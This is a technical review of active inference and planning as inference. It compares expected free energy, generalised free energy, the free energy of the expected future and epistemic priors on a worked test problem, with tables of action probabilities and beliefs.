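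Using a probability distribution as a success probability also makes the agent's choices depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Suppose the modeller divides outcome 1 into two equally likely versions that differ only in a detail the agent does not care about. To keep p_des summing to one, the modeller splits outcome 1's probability of 1/3 between them, giving each 1/6. The score of action 1 then falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and the agent takes action 2 two-thirds of the time, although neither the world nor the agent's preferences have changed. The split does not affect the risk term of expected free energy, because the predicted probability also divides in two and the KL divergence stays at log 3.

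We can fix this by treating the numbers as success probabilities. Each version of outcome 1 then keeps the value 1/3. The values no longer sum to one, but success probabilities do not have to. Gottwald and Braun question whether preferences should be expressed as a desired distribution at all, given that control as inference does not need one. This example supports their doubt, at least for agents that do not try to match p_des.

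### The test problem

Action 1 guarantees outcome 1, so its score is 1/3. Action 2 leads to outcomes 2 and 3 with equal probability, so its score is ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1/2, which is also 1/3. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two actions for any value of t.

Jeffrey's rule, which gave action 2 a probability of 2/3, uses the same ingredients, but Gottwald and Braun point out that it rescales for each goal before averaging. The direct proposal rescales after averaging, so an outcome that an action almost never produces adds almost nothing to that action's score. If action 2 produces outcome 3 once in a million tries and outcome 2 otherwise, its score is almost exactly 1/6, and action 1 gets probability 2/3. Ruling out outcome 3 makes almost no difference.

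Unlike the divergence rule, the proposal also ranks an action that guarantees outcome 3 above the other two. In this sense the agent maximises instead of matching, although it still often takes the inferior actions. The action that guarantees outcome 3 scores 1/2, so with equal priors the three actions get probabilities of 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7.

### Optimistic inference

The agent infers outcomes as well as action probabilities. Its beliefs about the outcome of action 2 come from rescaling the two terms of the score, 1/12 for outcome 2 and 1/4 for outcome 3, so that they sum to one. It therefore assigns outcome 3 a probability of 3/4, while the true probability is 1/2.

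This is called optimistic inference. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and colleagues explain that conditioning on reaching a goal favours futures in which chance events go the agent's way, even if the agent cannot control them. Suppose p_des is instead 1/3 for outcome 1, zero for outcome 2, which is a disaster, and 2/3 for outcome 3. Action 2 now carries an even chance of disaster, but its score is ½ × 2/3 = 1/3, so the agent is still indifferent between the two actions. If the agent takes action 2, it is certain that the disaster will not happen.

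Both numbers are calculated correctly. The score of 1/3 is the probability that action 2 leads to success, and outcome 3 accounts for three-quarters of those successes. But it would be a mistake to use 3/4 as a forecast. For example, a farmer who hires harvest workers based on such beliefs will hire too many.

The optimism also weakens the guarantee that Pearl's rule never lowers the average of the weights, which here is the average of p_des. In the original test problem, conditioning on success raises that average from 1/3 to 3/8, but only in the agent's beliefs. The action probabilities don't change, so the true average is still 1/3.

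An agent could avoid false forecasts by using the conditioned beliefs only to choose an action, then discarding them. Whether that choice is sound depends on what p_des means. If p_des gives the probability of some event under each outcome, and the agent wants to make that event as likely as possible, it should be indifferent in the test problem. If log p_des is a utility, as in the expected log-preference term of expected free energy, the agent should compare average utilities, and action 1 is better.

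### Fixing the beliefs the agent cannot control

We can remove the optimism by requiring q to keep the model's probabilities for everything except the action, so that the agent can choose its action without changing the predicted consequences.

Under this restriction, the free energy of each action is the average of −log p_des over the model's predicted outcomes, which is 1.099 for action 1 and 1.242 for action 2. Exponentiating the negatives gives 0.333 and 0.289, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives action 1 a probability of 0.536. The agent is no longer indifferent between the actions, even though the reference function is the same as before.

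The unrestricted agent scores an action by the arithmetic average of p_des over its outcomes. The restricted agent uses the geometric average, which for action 2 is √(1/6 × 1/2). The geometric average is never larger than the arithmetic one, and equals it only when all the action's possible outcomes have the same desired probability, so the restriction penalizes gambles. In the disaster example, the restricted agent never takes action 2, because that action's geometric average is zero.

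According to *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024), Levine's review imposes this restriction on the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another) to get correct results when the dynamics are random. The agent then maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its actions, so it varies its actions but is more likely to choose better ones.

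A modeller can also fix some of these beliefs and leave others free. In the mean-field version that Gottwald and Braun derive, the agent keeps the model's probabilities for observations given states (the likelihood) but may change its beliefs about which state it will reach. The reverse is possible too. The four combinations give action 1 these probabilities in the test problem:

| Beliefs that may depart from the model | t = 1 | t = 1/2 |
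|---|---|---|
| Dynamics and likelihood | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Dynamics only | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| Likelihood only | 0.536 | 0.500 |
| Neither | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The agent can be optimistic only if its beliefs about the random part of the model are free. The random part is the dynamics at t = 1 and the likelihood at t = 1/2. If one kind of belief is fixed and the other is free, the agent's choice depends on where the modeller put the randomness, as it did under expected free energy. This dependence disappears if both kinds are fixed or both are free.

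Modellers normally restrict q to save computation, and accept that it will miss the exact solution, p_φ. Here the modeller restricts q to avoid p_φ, because p_φ contains the optimism. What this agent does therefore depends on both the reference function and which beliefs the modeller allows to depart from the model.

### The planning correction

Another difficulty appears when the agent has several decisions to make. Suppose it must first go left or right, then press one of the ten buttons in the room it enters. In the left room, each button succeeds with probability 0.3. In the right room, one button always succeeds and the other nine always fail. The agent knows all this and can tell the buttons apart, so it should go right and press the button that works.

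If the agent instead conditions on success, and every action has the same prior probability, it goes left with probability 0.75. Going left succeeds with probability 0.3, and going right with probability 0.1, because the calculation treats the later button press as random. Yet once in the room on the right, the agent would infer that it should press the working button, and would do so every time. It undervalues that room because it doesn't take this later inference into account when deciding which way to go.

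Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues correct this by adding an entropy to the free energy. Assuming equal prior probabilities for the actions, the new objective is

F_plan(q) = F(q||φ) + Σ H_q(A_t|S_t)

where the sum runs over the time steps and H_q(A_t|S_t) is the average uncertainty about the action once the state is known. Free energy contains minus the entropy of q, so an agent that minimises it gains by spreading its beliefs over many actions. That is why a room with ten mediocre buttons looked better than a room with one perfect button. The added term cancels the gain.

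The correction follows from stating the problem as a search for the best policy:

1. The aim is to find the policy π(a|s) with the highest probability of success. To calculate this probability, we put π into the reference function in place of the prior over actions and sum over everything.
2. For any given policy, the log of this sum equals minus the lowest free energy that any q can reach.
3. The policy appears in the free energy only through the average of −log π(a|s) under q. This average is smallest when π equals q's own action probabilities, and its value is then H_q(A|S).

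So the agent can search over beliefs alone, instead of over policies and beliefs together, provided that it adds the entropy. The best policy is then q(a|s). Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove this for any number of steps, and show that the optimisation is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall. In the backward pass of belief propagation, the value of a state becomes the value of its best action instead of an average over actions. In the example, the room on the right is now worth 1 and the room on the left 0.3, so the agent always goes right.

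The correction has to cancel the entropy of actions *given the state*. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that cancelling the entropy of the whole action sequence instead gives the best fixed plan, which cannot react to chance events. This plan is also harder to find, since no efficient general method is known even for a simple chain of states where the best policy is easy to compute.

Toussaint and Storkey found the best policy in a different way. They included the policy in the model, treated success as observed, and used expectation-maximisation to adjust the policy's parameters to make success as likely as possible. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues consider this closer to learning than to inference, because it changes the model. When there is only one decision, the method is equivalent to conditioning on success repeatedly, using the action probabilities from each round as the prior for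 the next. In the three-action version of the test problem, the probability of the action that guarantees outcome 3 rises from 0.429 after one round to 0.529 after two and 0.966 after ten.

#### When the correction gives expected reward

On its own, the correction does not turn inference into the maximisation of expected reward, although Nuijten and colleagues describe it this way in their work on expected free energy-based planning and in the main text of *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*. The test problem has only one decision, so the correction leaves the scores at 1/3 each and does not change the agent's belief that action 2 will produce outcome 3 with probability 3/4.

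Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues get expected reward by adding a parameter, λ, and defining the probability of success as proportional to exp(λ × reward). After dividing by λ, the quantity to maximise becomes

(average reward under q) − (1/λ) × (KL divergence from q's dynamics to the model's)

The second term penalises optimism. At λ = 1, the agent can assume somewhat better luck than its model predicts if the gain in average reward exceeds the penalty. As λ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the agent must keep the model's dynamics and can only maximise expected reward.

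In the test problem at t = 1, with log p_des as the reward, the results are:

| λ | Believed probability of outcome 3 after action 2 | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.900 | −1.099 | −0.987 |
| 1 | 0.750 | −1.099 | −1.099 |
| 1/2 | 0.634 | −1.099 | −1.168 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | −1.099 | −1.242 |

The corrected agent always takes the action with the higher value, so it chooses action 1 for any λ below 1 and action 2 for any λ above 1. The two actions happen to tie at λ = 1, the value the direct proposal uses. Higher values of λ make the agent seek risk, and as λ goes to infinity, it judges each action by the best outcome that action could produce.

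Keeping the model's dynamics therefore prevents the agent from counting on luck, and adding the correction prevents it from valuing uncertainty about its own actions. If the dynamics are kept but the correction is left out, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.536. With both, it always takes action 1, as an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would.

If every action has a single certain result, the agent cannot be optimistic about its luck, because any other belief about the result makes the free energy infinite. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that methods which look for the single most probable future are adequate for planning in deterministic environments, but that their weaknesses appear as the dynamics become more random. In the grid-world experiments by Nuijten and colleagues, the correction alone brought only modest gains.

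### No reward for information

The score in the direct proposal depends only on p_des and the predicted outcomes, so it has no term for what the agent would learn. Fixing the dynamics or adding the correction doesn't introduce one. An agent with no preferences is therefore indifferent between looking and shutting its eyes, whereas the agent that minimised expected free energy over observations looked two-thirds of the time.

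This need not be a fault for an agent that does have preferences. A planner that lets later actions depend on what the agent will have observed by then already assigns value to useful information.

The planning correction does not produce such a planner when part of the state is hidden. Its policy lets the action depend on the state, which is appropriate only if the agent can see the state. If the state in the example of the rat in the T-shaped maze includes the location of the reward, one policy is "go to the arm with the reward". This policy has an expected log-preference of 2.88 and does not require a visit to the cue. The rat cannot follow it, because it does not know which arm has the reward. The cue appears worthless because the calculation assumes the rat already knows what it could learn only from the cue.

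Leaving the unknown quantity out of the state causes the opposite problem. Nuijten and colleagues tested agents on RockSample, where an agent can check rocks of unknown quality from a distance, collect them, or exit. Their planner holds its beliefs about the rocks fixed while it plans, so it cannot plan to collect a rock after a good reading and skip it after a bad one. Collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average, so the agents without a term for information about the rocks never checked any and walked straight to the exit.

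In both cases, a planner that took the agent's future beliefs into account would assign value to checking, even if its objective contained only reward. Such planning takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of observations. It also cannot account for benefits beyond the planning horizon. An agent that plans three steps ahead has no reason to explore a building whose layout will be useful only at step ten. A separate reward for information can help in these cases, but the modeller has to add it and choose its weight.

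## Extending free energy to observations not yet made

Expected free energy includes a reward for information with a fixed weight of one. Its proponents argue that this reward follows from minimising free energy in the future. We can check this by writing down the free energy of a future observation and seeing whether the reward appears. But variational free energy requires an observation the agent has already made. To extend it, researchers have treated the future observation either as one more unknown or as data that the agent will have later. The resulting agents differ in the quantity they minimise as well as in the reference function.

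### Generalised free energy

The standard model has no factor for an observation that has not yet arrived. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, show that future time steps therefore add only a complexity term to each plan's free energy. This term is the KL divergence from the agent's beliefs about future states to the states its model predicts. It does not depend on preferences, so the standard scheme has to include them through the prior over plans.

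Parr and Friston instead treat the future observation as a hidden variable and multiply p_des into the model. For each action, the agent minimises

G_gen(a) = average of [ log q(x′|a) + log q(s′|a) − log( p_des(x′) p0(x′|s′) p0(s′|a) ) ]

The average is over states drawn from q(s′|a) and the observations those states produce. Grouping the logarithms gives

G_gen(a) = complexity + risk + ambiguity

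Expected free energy, with preferences over observations, is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Minimising over the action probabilities makes each probability proportional to p0(a) exp(−G_gen(a)). The standard scheme has the same three terms in the exponent, because complexity comes from the plan's free energy and risk and ambiguity come from the prior, so beliefs about plans have the same form in both versions.

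The standard and generalised agents form different beliefs about states. The standard agent fits its beliefs to the model alone, so they stay accurate. The generalised agent fits them to the whole sum, which pulls them towards states that produce preferred observations. In the test problem at t = 1, the generalised agent takes action 2 with probability 0.651 and overestimates the chance of outcome 3, like the expected free energy agent that accounts for how G depends on its beliefs and leaves out Z. At t = 1/2, states 2 and 3 produce the same observations, so the generalised agent gains nothing by distorting its beliefs, and it takes action 1 with probability 0.536.

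Parr and Friston compared the two agents in a T-maze whose reward appeared in the correct arm 90% of the time. Both agents visited the cue first, then collected the reward. But at the start, the standard agent expected to stay at the cue, while the generalised agent expected to end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward.

They consider this optimism useful and argue that nobody would shop for ingredients without believing that dinner will follow. Their own simulation is evidence against this. The standard agent did not expect to reach the reward when it set off for the cue, but went anyway because the cue was informative.

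#### What the same reference gives in ordinary free energy

Multiplying p_des into the likelihood leaves something that no longer sums to one over observations. Parr and Friston restore this by dividing by

Z(s′) = Σ p0(x′|s′) p_des(x′)

Gottwald and Braun object that this renormalised reference is useless in an ordinary variational free energy. Because the new likelihood sums to one over x′, inference returns the action prior, as it did when the farmer conditioned on the past harvest. They conclude that minimising the generalised functional is not Bayesian inference, and do not discuss it further.

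The generalised functional avoids this result because it contains log q(x′|a) + log q(s′|a), whereas ordinary free energy contains the logarithm of the joint belief, log q(x′, s′|a). On average, these differ by the mutual information between state and observation, which is the information gain. Generalised free energy is therefore ordinary free energy minus information gain. Parr and Friston come close to saying this when they attribute the agent's curiosity to the difference between the joint belief and the product of its marginals, and note that without this difference their updates would be a standard algorithm for missing data.

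Another problem is that Parr and Friston drop Z from the functional as a constant, although it depends on the state. Z is the average of p_des over the observations that the state produces, so dividing by it removes the advantage of states that produce preferred observations. At t = 1, each state has only one possible observation, so renormalising removes p_des from the model altogether. If we keep Z in the generalised functional, the agent takes action 2 with probability 2/3 whatever p_des is, because action 2 has more varied results.

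The scheme therefore needs the reference without Z. Using that reference in ordinary free energy gives the direct proposal, which has no reward for information. Parr and Friston add this reward by changing the functional.

### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues treat the future observation as data that will arrive. They imagine that the agent has made the observation and inferred the state from it, calculate the free energy at that point, and average over the observations the agent predicts. Write b(x′, s′) for their biased generative model. The free energy of the future is

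F_future(a) = average of [ log q(s′|x′, a) − log b(x′, s′) ]

Expected free energy has the belief before the observation in place of the belief after it:

G(a) = average of [ log q(s′|a) − log b(x′, s′) ]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the average of log( q(s′|x′, a) / q(s′|a) ), which is the information gain. So

G(a) = F_future(a) − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the reward for information in G is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

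They defend F_future as the natural extension because it keeps two properties of variational free energy. It compares a posterior with a generative model, and it is never lower than the surprise it is meant to limit. We can see the second property by splitting b into a distribution over observations and a posterior over states:

F_future(a) = average of −log b(x′) + average of KL( q(S′|x′, a) || b(S′|x′) )

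The first term is the expected surprise under the agent's preferences, and the second cannot be negative, so their sum is never less than the expected surprise. G can be less. For action 2 at t = 1, G is 0.549 and the expected surprise is 1.242. Lowering G can therefore move it further below the expected surprise without reducing that surprise. This is also a counterexample to Parr and Friston's statement that their functional, G_gen, is an upper bound on expected surprise, because G_gen equals G when the agent's predictions are accurate.

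Millidge and colleagues also examined attempts to derive G as a bound on surprise. One attempt gives the right expression inside the average, but averages over states and observations drawn independently. Replacing this with the correct average requires assuming that observations carry no information about states. Another attempt assumes that beliefs are the same before and after the observation. Both assumptions make the information gain zero, which removes the term the derivations were supposed to explain.

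#### Where the bias enters

Their stronger claim is that F_future actively discourages exploration. To show this, they split b differently, into a biased likelihood and the agent's own prediction of the state, b(x′|s′) q(s′|a). This gives

F_future(a) = average of −log b(x′|s′) + information gain

Information gain now counts as a cost. But the split of G used for comparison combines a biased distribution over observations with the agent's own posterior, b(x′) q(s′|x′, a). The two sides of the comparison therefore use different models of the future, so two things change at once.

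The effect is easy to see if we give both functionals the same b. The table shows the probability of action 1 in the test problem, with exact inference and three ways of putting p_des into the biased model.

| Biased model b(x′, s′) | F_future, t = 1 | F_future, t = 1/2 | G, t = 1 | G, t = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_des(x′) p0(s′\|x′, a) | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.366 | 0.536 |
| p_des(x′) p0(s′\|a) | 0.698 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
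| p_des(x′) p0(x′\|s′) p0(s′\|a) | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.536 | 0.698 |

In the top row, the bias affects only observations, so the biased model has the same posterior over states as the agent. The two posteriors cancel, and F_future reduces to the expected surprise. The agent maximises expected log-preference, softened by the softmax, and is neutral about information, whereas G still rewards it. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge this case in an appendix.

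The middle row replaces the likelihood with p_des, so observations no longer depend on states. F_future now penalises information, so the agent avoids action 2 more strongly at t = 1, when that action would reveal the state. But G does not reward information under this model either.

The bottom row uses the likelihood multiplied by p_des, which is the reference function of the direct proposal. F_future now penalises unpredictable observations whether or not the agent can learn from them, so t makes no difference. The penalty is larger than under ordinary free energy with the same reference and accurate predictions, which gave action 1 a probability of 0.536. This is because ordinary free energy treats the future observation as an unknown, whose entropy lowers the free energy, while F_future treats it as data.

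So the free energy of the future need not discourage exploration. But the difference between the two functionals is the same in every row, and that difference undermines the claim that curiosity follows from minimising free energy.

A defender of G can reply that the discrepancy is temporary. As the agent learns, the information gain shrinks and G approaches the expected surprise. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a heuristic argument, but point out that people justify any exploration bonus in the same way. They suspect that a proper derivation of exploration would need a model of several connected time steps, including what the agent learns along the way.

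### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues then propose a functional of their own. They start from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts resemble what it desires, and apply this to states and observations together:

F_expected(a) = KL( q(X′, S′|a) || b(X′, S′) )

They call this the free energy of the expected future, and it equals F_future minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Parr and Friston use the same phrase for a different quantity, the future part of their own functional.

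The agent now has an accurate model that supplies its predictions and a biased copy that supplies the target, so its desires do not distort its predictions. Once an observation has arrived, its entropy is zero and F_expected becomes ordinary variational free energy, provided that the agent does not want the present to be different. Millidge and colleagues count this as an advantage over G, because one functional can then be used for both perception and planning.

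It also gives the action probabilities without a specially designed prior. Take φ(x′, s′, a) = b(x′, s′) p0(a) as the reference function, and require q to keep the accurate model's predictions for each action. The variational free energy is then

F(q||φ) = Σ q(a) F_expected(a) + KL( q(A) || p0(A) )

and its minimum gives each action a probability proportional to p0(a) exp(−F_expected(a)). The reference does not change while the agent fits q to it. But the restriction on q is essential, because it is the only place where the agent's knowledge of what its actions do enters the calculation. Without it, the agent would believe that its wishes will come true whatever it does, and would choose actions according to p0(a).

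#### How the information term cancels

Millidge and colleagues put the bias on observations and split the functional into two terms:

F_expected(a) = average of KL( p0(X′|s′) || p_des(X′) ) − information gain

The second term is the same as in G, and they infer that agents of the two kinds will necessarily explore in the same way. That does not follow, because the first term also changes with how informative the observations are. These are the values for action 2:

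| | t = 1 | t = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence of each state's observations from p_des | 1.242 | 0.549 |
| Information gain | 0.693 | 0 |
| F_expected | 0.549 | 0.549 |

At t = 1 the agent learns the state, but each state always produces the same observation, which matches a spread-out p_des poorly. At t = 1/2 the agent learns nothing, but each state's observations match p_des better, by exactly the amount of information the agent would have gained at t = 1.

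The cancellation is general. The joint divergence splits, as before, into a part for observations and a remainder for states:

F_expected(a) = KL( q(X′|a) || b(X′) ) + average of KL( q(S′|x′, a) || b(S′|x′) )

If inference is exact and the biased model shares the agent's posterior, the second term is zero, which leaves the 2013 divergence rule applied to observations. In the test problem, action 1 therefore has probability 0.366 and action 2 has 0.634 for any value of t.

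This removes an odd feature of expected free energy, which scored the same gamble differently depending on where the modeller put the randomness. But it brings back the faults of the divergence rule, including its preference for action 2 over an action that guarantees the best outcome. The agent also cannot tell information from noise. In one version of the earlier example, the agent can look for an object or shut its eyes, and shutting them produces a "left" or "right" signal at random. If the agent wants both signals equally, F_expected is zero for both actions, so the agent is indifferent between them. With the same preferences, an agent that minimises G looks with probability 2/3.

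Millidge and colleagues notice that this happens because F_expected equals G minus the ambiguity, and so favours states whose observations are hard to predict. They describe the subtracted ambiguity as a further exploratory term, but in the example it rewards random signals exactly as much as the information gain rewards useful ones.

### When a reward for information survives

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, whose co-authors include Parr and Friston, build a general framework on the same kind of joint divergence. They compare the actual distribution of inputs x and latent variables z with a target distribution over both. The latent variables can be hidden states, model parameters, actions or longer-lasting skills. They split the divergence as follows, with q for the actual distribution and b for the target:

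KL( q(X, Z) || b(X, Z) ) = average of KL( q(X|z) || b(X) ) − average of [ log b(z|x) − log q(z) ]

The last average is a lower bound on the mutual information between inputs and latent variables. An agent that reduces the joint divergence therefore seems to have a reason to seek informative inputs, though the strength of that reason depends on the target. Hafner and colleagues call a target expressive if it captures the dependence between x and z, and factorised if it treats them as independent. On their account, expressive targets yield information gain when z is a state or a parameter, and empowerment when z is an action. Control as inference does not reward mutual information because its target is factorised.

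But the other term in the split also contains the mutual information, with the opposite sign. When the target's posterior b(z|x) equals the actual posterior, the bound is exact and the two contributions cancel, as they did in the test problem. The reward remains only if the two posteriors differ in a way that favours informative actions.

The agent that can look or shut its eyes illustrates this. Suppose its beliefs stay accurate and its preferences over the two signals stay equal, and only the way the target relates the signal to the object's location changes.

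| Target | Divergence if it looks | Divergence if it shuts its eyes | Probability of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's own posterior after each action | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Signal matches location with probability 0.9, whatever the action | 0.105 | 0.511 | 0.600 |
| Signal and location are independent | 0.693 | 0 | 0.333 |

The agent looks more often with the 0.9 target, because the modeller has specified a desired world in which signals reveal locations, but prefers not to look with the independent target. An expressive target can therefore reward information, but only if it stays the same across actions instead of changing to match the posterior each action would produce.

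Hafner and colleagues' agents also infer their latent variables under the target, which serves as their world model. If this inference is exact, the posteriors match again and only KL( q(X) || b(X) ) is left. Curiosity then has to come from the range of inputs that are probable under the world model, b(X). They predict that the agent will settle into a niche where it meets inputs in proportion to how well its model can explain them. They recommend flexible models, which give high probability to many inputs and so lead to larger niches. Their paper contains no experiments to test this.

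*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) defends the joint divergence as a reasonable proxy for the divergence over observations because the joint divergence is an upper bound. The table shows that this defence is weak, since the divergence over observations is zero for both actions under all three targets. Every difference in behaviour therefore comes from the gap between the two divergences.

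The information term affects the agent's choices in one other case, when every action has the same ambiguity. F_expected and G then differ only by a constant, so they rank all actions in the same order, and an agent that minimises F_expected explores just as one that minimises G does.

### An early test on control tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020), Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues used the free energy of the expected future in a reinforcement-learning agent. They wanted to try continuous control at a time when most active inference simulations had used small, discrete problems.

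Their agent trained a set of neural networks to predict how the environment changes, and used disagreement among the networks to measure its uncertainty about the model's parameters. It treated reward as an observation, with a desired distribution centred on the highest possible reward. At each step it searched for a good 30-step sequence of actions, refining 700 candidates over seven rounds, and carried out the first action of the result. The agent could observe the environment's state directly, so it sought information only about the parameters.

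Two of the tasks gave a reward only at the goal. In the first, mountain car, the agent performed optimally after a single trial. A version without the information term usually failed to find the goal, as did one that sought transitions with high predicted variance. In the second, catching a ball in a cup, all three agents did about equally well and levelled off after around 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that random movements were enough to find the reward there.

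The agent also learned to make a simulated cheetah run and flip, and its performance was substantially better than what soft actor-critic, a leading method of the time, achieved after 100 episodes. In a maze without rewards, it covered more ground than an agent that moved at random. These comparisons are weaker evidence of what the information term contributes. Soft actor-critic does not learn a model of the environment, so planning with a model may explain the advantage, and almost any systematic exploration should beat random movement.

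The experiments also provide no evidence for preferring F_expected to G. The agent's reward model assumed the same amount of noise in every state, so the ambiguity was constant and the two functionals would have ranked the candidate plans identically.

The information term depends on an approximation. In the paper's formulas, the observations are rewards, and the parameters affect rewards only through the states. If both distributions shared exact posteriors, the joint divergence would reduce to the divergence over rewards, and the agent would gain nothing extra by learning about the parameters. Tschantz and colleagues approximate the information gain as the sum of two terms, the information that rewards give about states and the information that states give about parameters. The exact information gain contains only the first term. They keep the second and drop the first because the agent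 already sees the states. The mountain-car result is evidence that curiosity about parameters helps when rewards are rare, but that curiosity came from the approximation, not from the divergence the agent was meant to minimise.

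## Adding terms that reward information: epistemic priors and information constraints

Generalised free energy and the free energy of the expected future both reward information by changing the functional that the agent minimises. Since 2025, a group at Eindhoven University of Technology has tried to keep ordinary variational free energy and change only the reference function. Under the free energy principle, all cognition comes from minimising variational free energy, so Nuijten and colleagues argue that plans should come from it too, and not from a separately designed search over action sequences. The group also had a practical motive. Thijs van de Laar and Magnus Koudahl had followed Parr and Friston by subtracting information gain from the free energy of future time steps only. In the first version of the group's planning paper, from April 2025, Bert de Vries and colleagues object that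 software would then need two sets of calculations for every part of a model, one for ordinary inference and one for planning.

### Three priors built from the agent's own beliefs

The construction begins with the direct proposal's reference function, the generative model multiplied by p_des, with preferences over hidden states. Nuijten and colleagues then multiply in three further factors, which they call epistemic priors. Write θ for any unknown parameters of the model, such as which of several maps is correct, and H_q for an entropy calculated from the agent's beliefs q. The reference function is

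φ(x′, s′, θ, a) = p0(x′, s′, θ, a) × p_des(s′) × e(a) × e(s′) × e(x′, s′)

and the epistemic priors are

e(a) = exp( H_q(S′|a) )

e(s′) = exp( −average over θ of H_q(X′|s′, θ) )

e(x′, s′) = exp( KL( q(θ|x′, s′) || q(θ|s′) ) )

The factor e(a) favours actions that could lead to many different states. The factor e(s′) favours states with predictable observations, and e(x′, s′) favours observations from which the agent learns about the parameters.

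Free energy contains the average of −log φ, so each factor adds a term of its own:

1. p_des(s′) and e(a) together add the average of −log p_des(s′) minus the entropy of the predicted states, which is the risk over states.
2. e(s′) adds the ambiguity.
3. e(x′, s′) subtracts the expected information gain about the parameters, which the literature calls novelty.
4. The model p0 is all that remains under the logarithm, and it leaves KL(q||p0), the complexity.

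The first three items make up expected free energy with preferences over states and a novelty term, so

F(q||φ) = Σ q(a) G(a) + KL(q||p0)

The derivation assumes that once the state is known, beliefs about observations and parameters do not depend on the action. Minimising over the action probabilities then gives

q(a) ∝ p0(a) exp( −G(a) − C(a) )

where C(a) is the complexity of the agent's beliefs about what follows action a. Nuijten and colleagues point out that the formula itself is not new. Their contribution is to obtain it by minimising a variational free energy.

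### The old objective without its normaliser

This objective is close to one that Gottwald and Braun had already criticised. In the standard scheme, the prior over actions is p0(A) exp(−G(A))/Z, and G depends on q. If we write out the total free energy of that scheme, leaving aside the past observation, we get

expected G + KL(q||p0) + log Z

Nuijten and colleagues use the same expression as their objective, but without log Z, and they multiply preferences over states into the model instead of putting preferences over observations inside the score. The usual algorithms ignored how beliefs about states affect G, but the agent's minimisation now includes that effect. This partly answers Gottwald and Braun's complaint that nobody could say what such a minimisation achieves, since the result is the lowest sum of expected G and complexity.

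The drawback is that the agent's beliefs are wishful. In the test problem at t = 1, preferences over states and outcomes are the same, so the results match those for the total free energy without Z. The agent believes that outcome 3 will follow action 2 with probability 0.634, and it gives action 1 a probability of 0.349.

In the 2025 version, de Vries and colleagues interpret the complexity term as a drive to limit the damage from restricted computation, such as mean-field beliefs or a deadline. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent in the test problem accepts a complexity of 0.036 for action 2 even though its beliefs are unrestricted. Moving its forecast towards p_des lowers the risk by more than that.

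The factor e(a) also shares a fault with the divergence rule. Nuijten and colleagues interpret it as a preference for keeping several future states open. But the agent in the test problem cannot choose whether action 2 leads to state 2 or state 3, so the factor rewards randomness that gives the agent no extra choice. If we add a third action that guarantees outcome 3, the best outcome, the three actions get probabilities of 0.229, 0.427 and 0.344. The agent is again more likely to gamble on action 2 than to take the certain best outcome, by a slightly larger margin than under the divergence rule.

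### When the normaliser is not a constant

As defined above, e(a) is at least 1 for every action, so it is not a probability distribution. Nuijten and colleagues say that one may rescale it to sum to one because this only adds a constant to the free energy. But the added term, log Σₐ exp(H_q(S′|a)), depends on q, so it can move the minimum.

It does so in the test problem. With e(a) rescaled, the free energy is a constant plus two terms. The first is the direct proposal's objective for the agent's beliefs about states. It is lowest when outcome 3 has probability 3/4 after action 2, and its value is then the same for both actions. The second is KL(q(A)||e(A)), which is zero when the action probabilities equal the rescaled prior. Both terms can be at their minimum at once. The entropy of (1/4, 3/4) is 0.562, so action 1 gets a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.562)), or 0.363.

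| What sums to one | Probability of action 1 | Believed probability of outcome 3 after action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.349 | 0.634 |
| The epistemic prior e(a) | 0.363 | 0.750 |
| The whole reweighted prior over actions, using Z | 0.366 | 0.500 |

The action probabilities are close together, but the beliefs range from accurate to very optimistic.

The result also depends on the algorithm. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) compute the epistemic priors from the current beliefs, hold those priors fixed while ordinary message passing updates the beliefs, and repeat. In the test problem, the agent starts with uninformative beliefs, which make e(a) equal for both actions. The first round therefore gives the same answer as the direct proposal, with probability 1/2 for each action and 3/4 for outcome 3 after action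 2. The second round uses the entropy of those beliefs, 0.562, and changes the probability of action 1 to 0.363, after which nothing changes.

So alternating updates miss the minimum of the free energy they are meant to minimise. Without rescaling e(a), the free energy is 0.778 where they settle and 0.739 at the true minimum. The updates match the rescaled version only because the two actions tie under the direct proposal. Nuijten and colleagues warn that the derivation is no longer exact when the priors come from one set of beliefs and the optimisation is over another. They say this does no harm if the procedure converges, but they cannot guarantee that it will. In the test problem it converges, but not to the true minimum.

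### The priors as entropy corrections

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* removes the ambiguity about rescaling. Its main theorem does without the epistemic priors and writes their contribution as entropies added to the direct proposal's free energy. Let A_t be the action in state S_t, leading to state S_{t+1} and observation X_{t+1}. Nuijten and colleagues prove that the free energy with epistemic priors equals

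F(q||p0 × p_des) + Σ [ 2H(X_{t+1}|S_{t+1}, θ) − H(S_{t+1}|S_t, A_t) − H(X_{t+1}|S_{t+1}) ]

The sum is over time steps. One of the two copies of H(X_{t+1}|S_{t+1}, θ) is the ambiguity. The other, added to −H(X_{t+1}|S_{t+1}), gives minus the novelty. The novelty is the information an observation gives about θ, which equals the uncertainty about the observation when θ is unknown minus the uncertainty when θ is known. The equation is exact for priors that have not been rescaled, so it selects 0.349 in the test problem.

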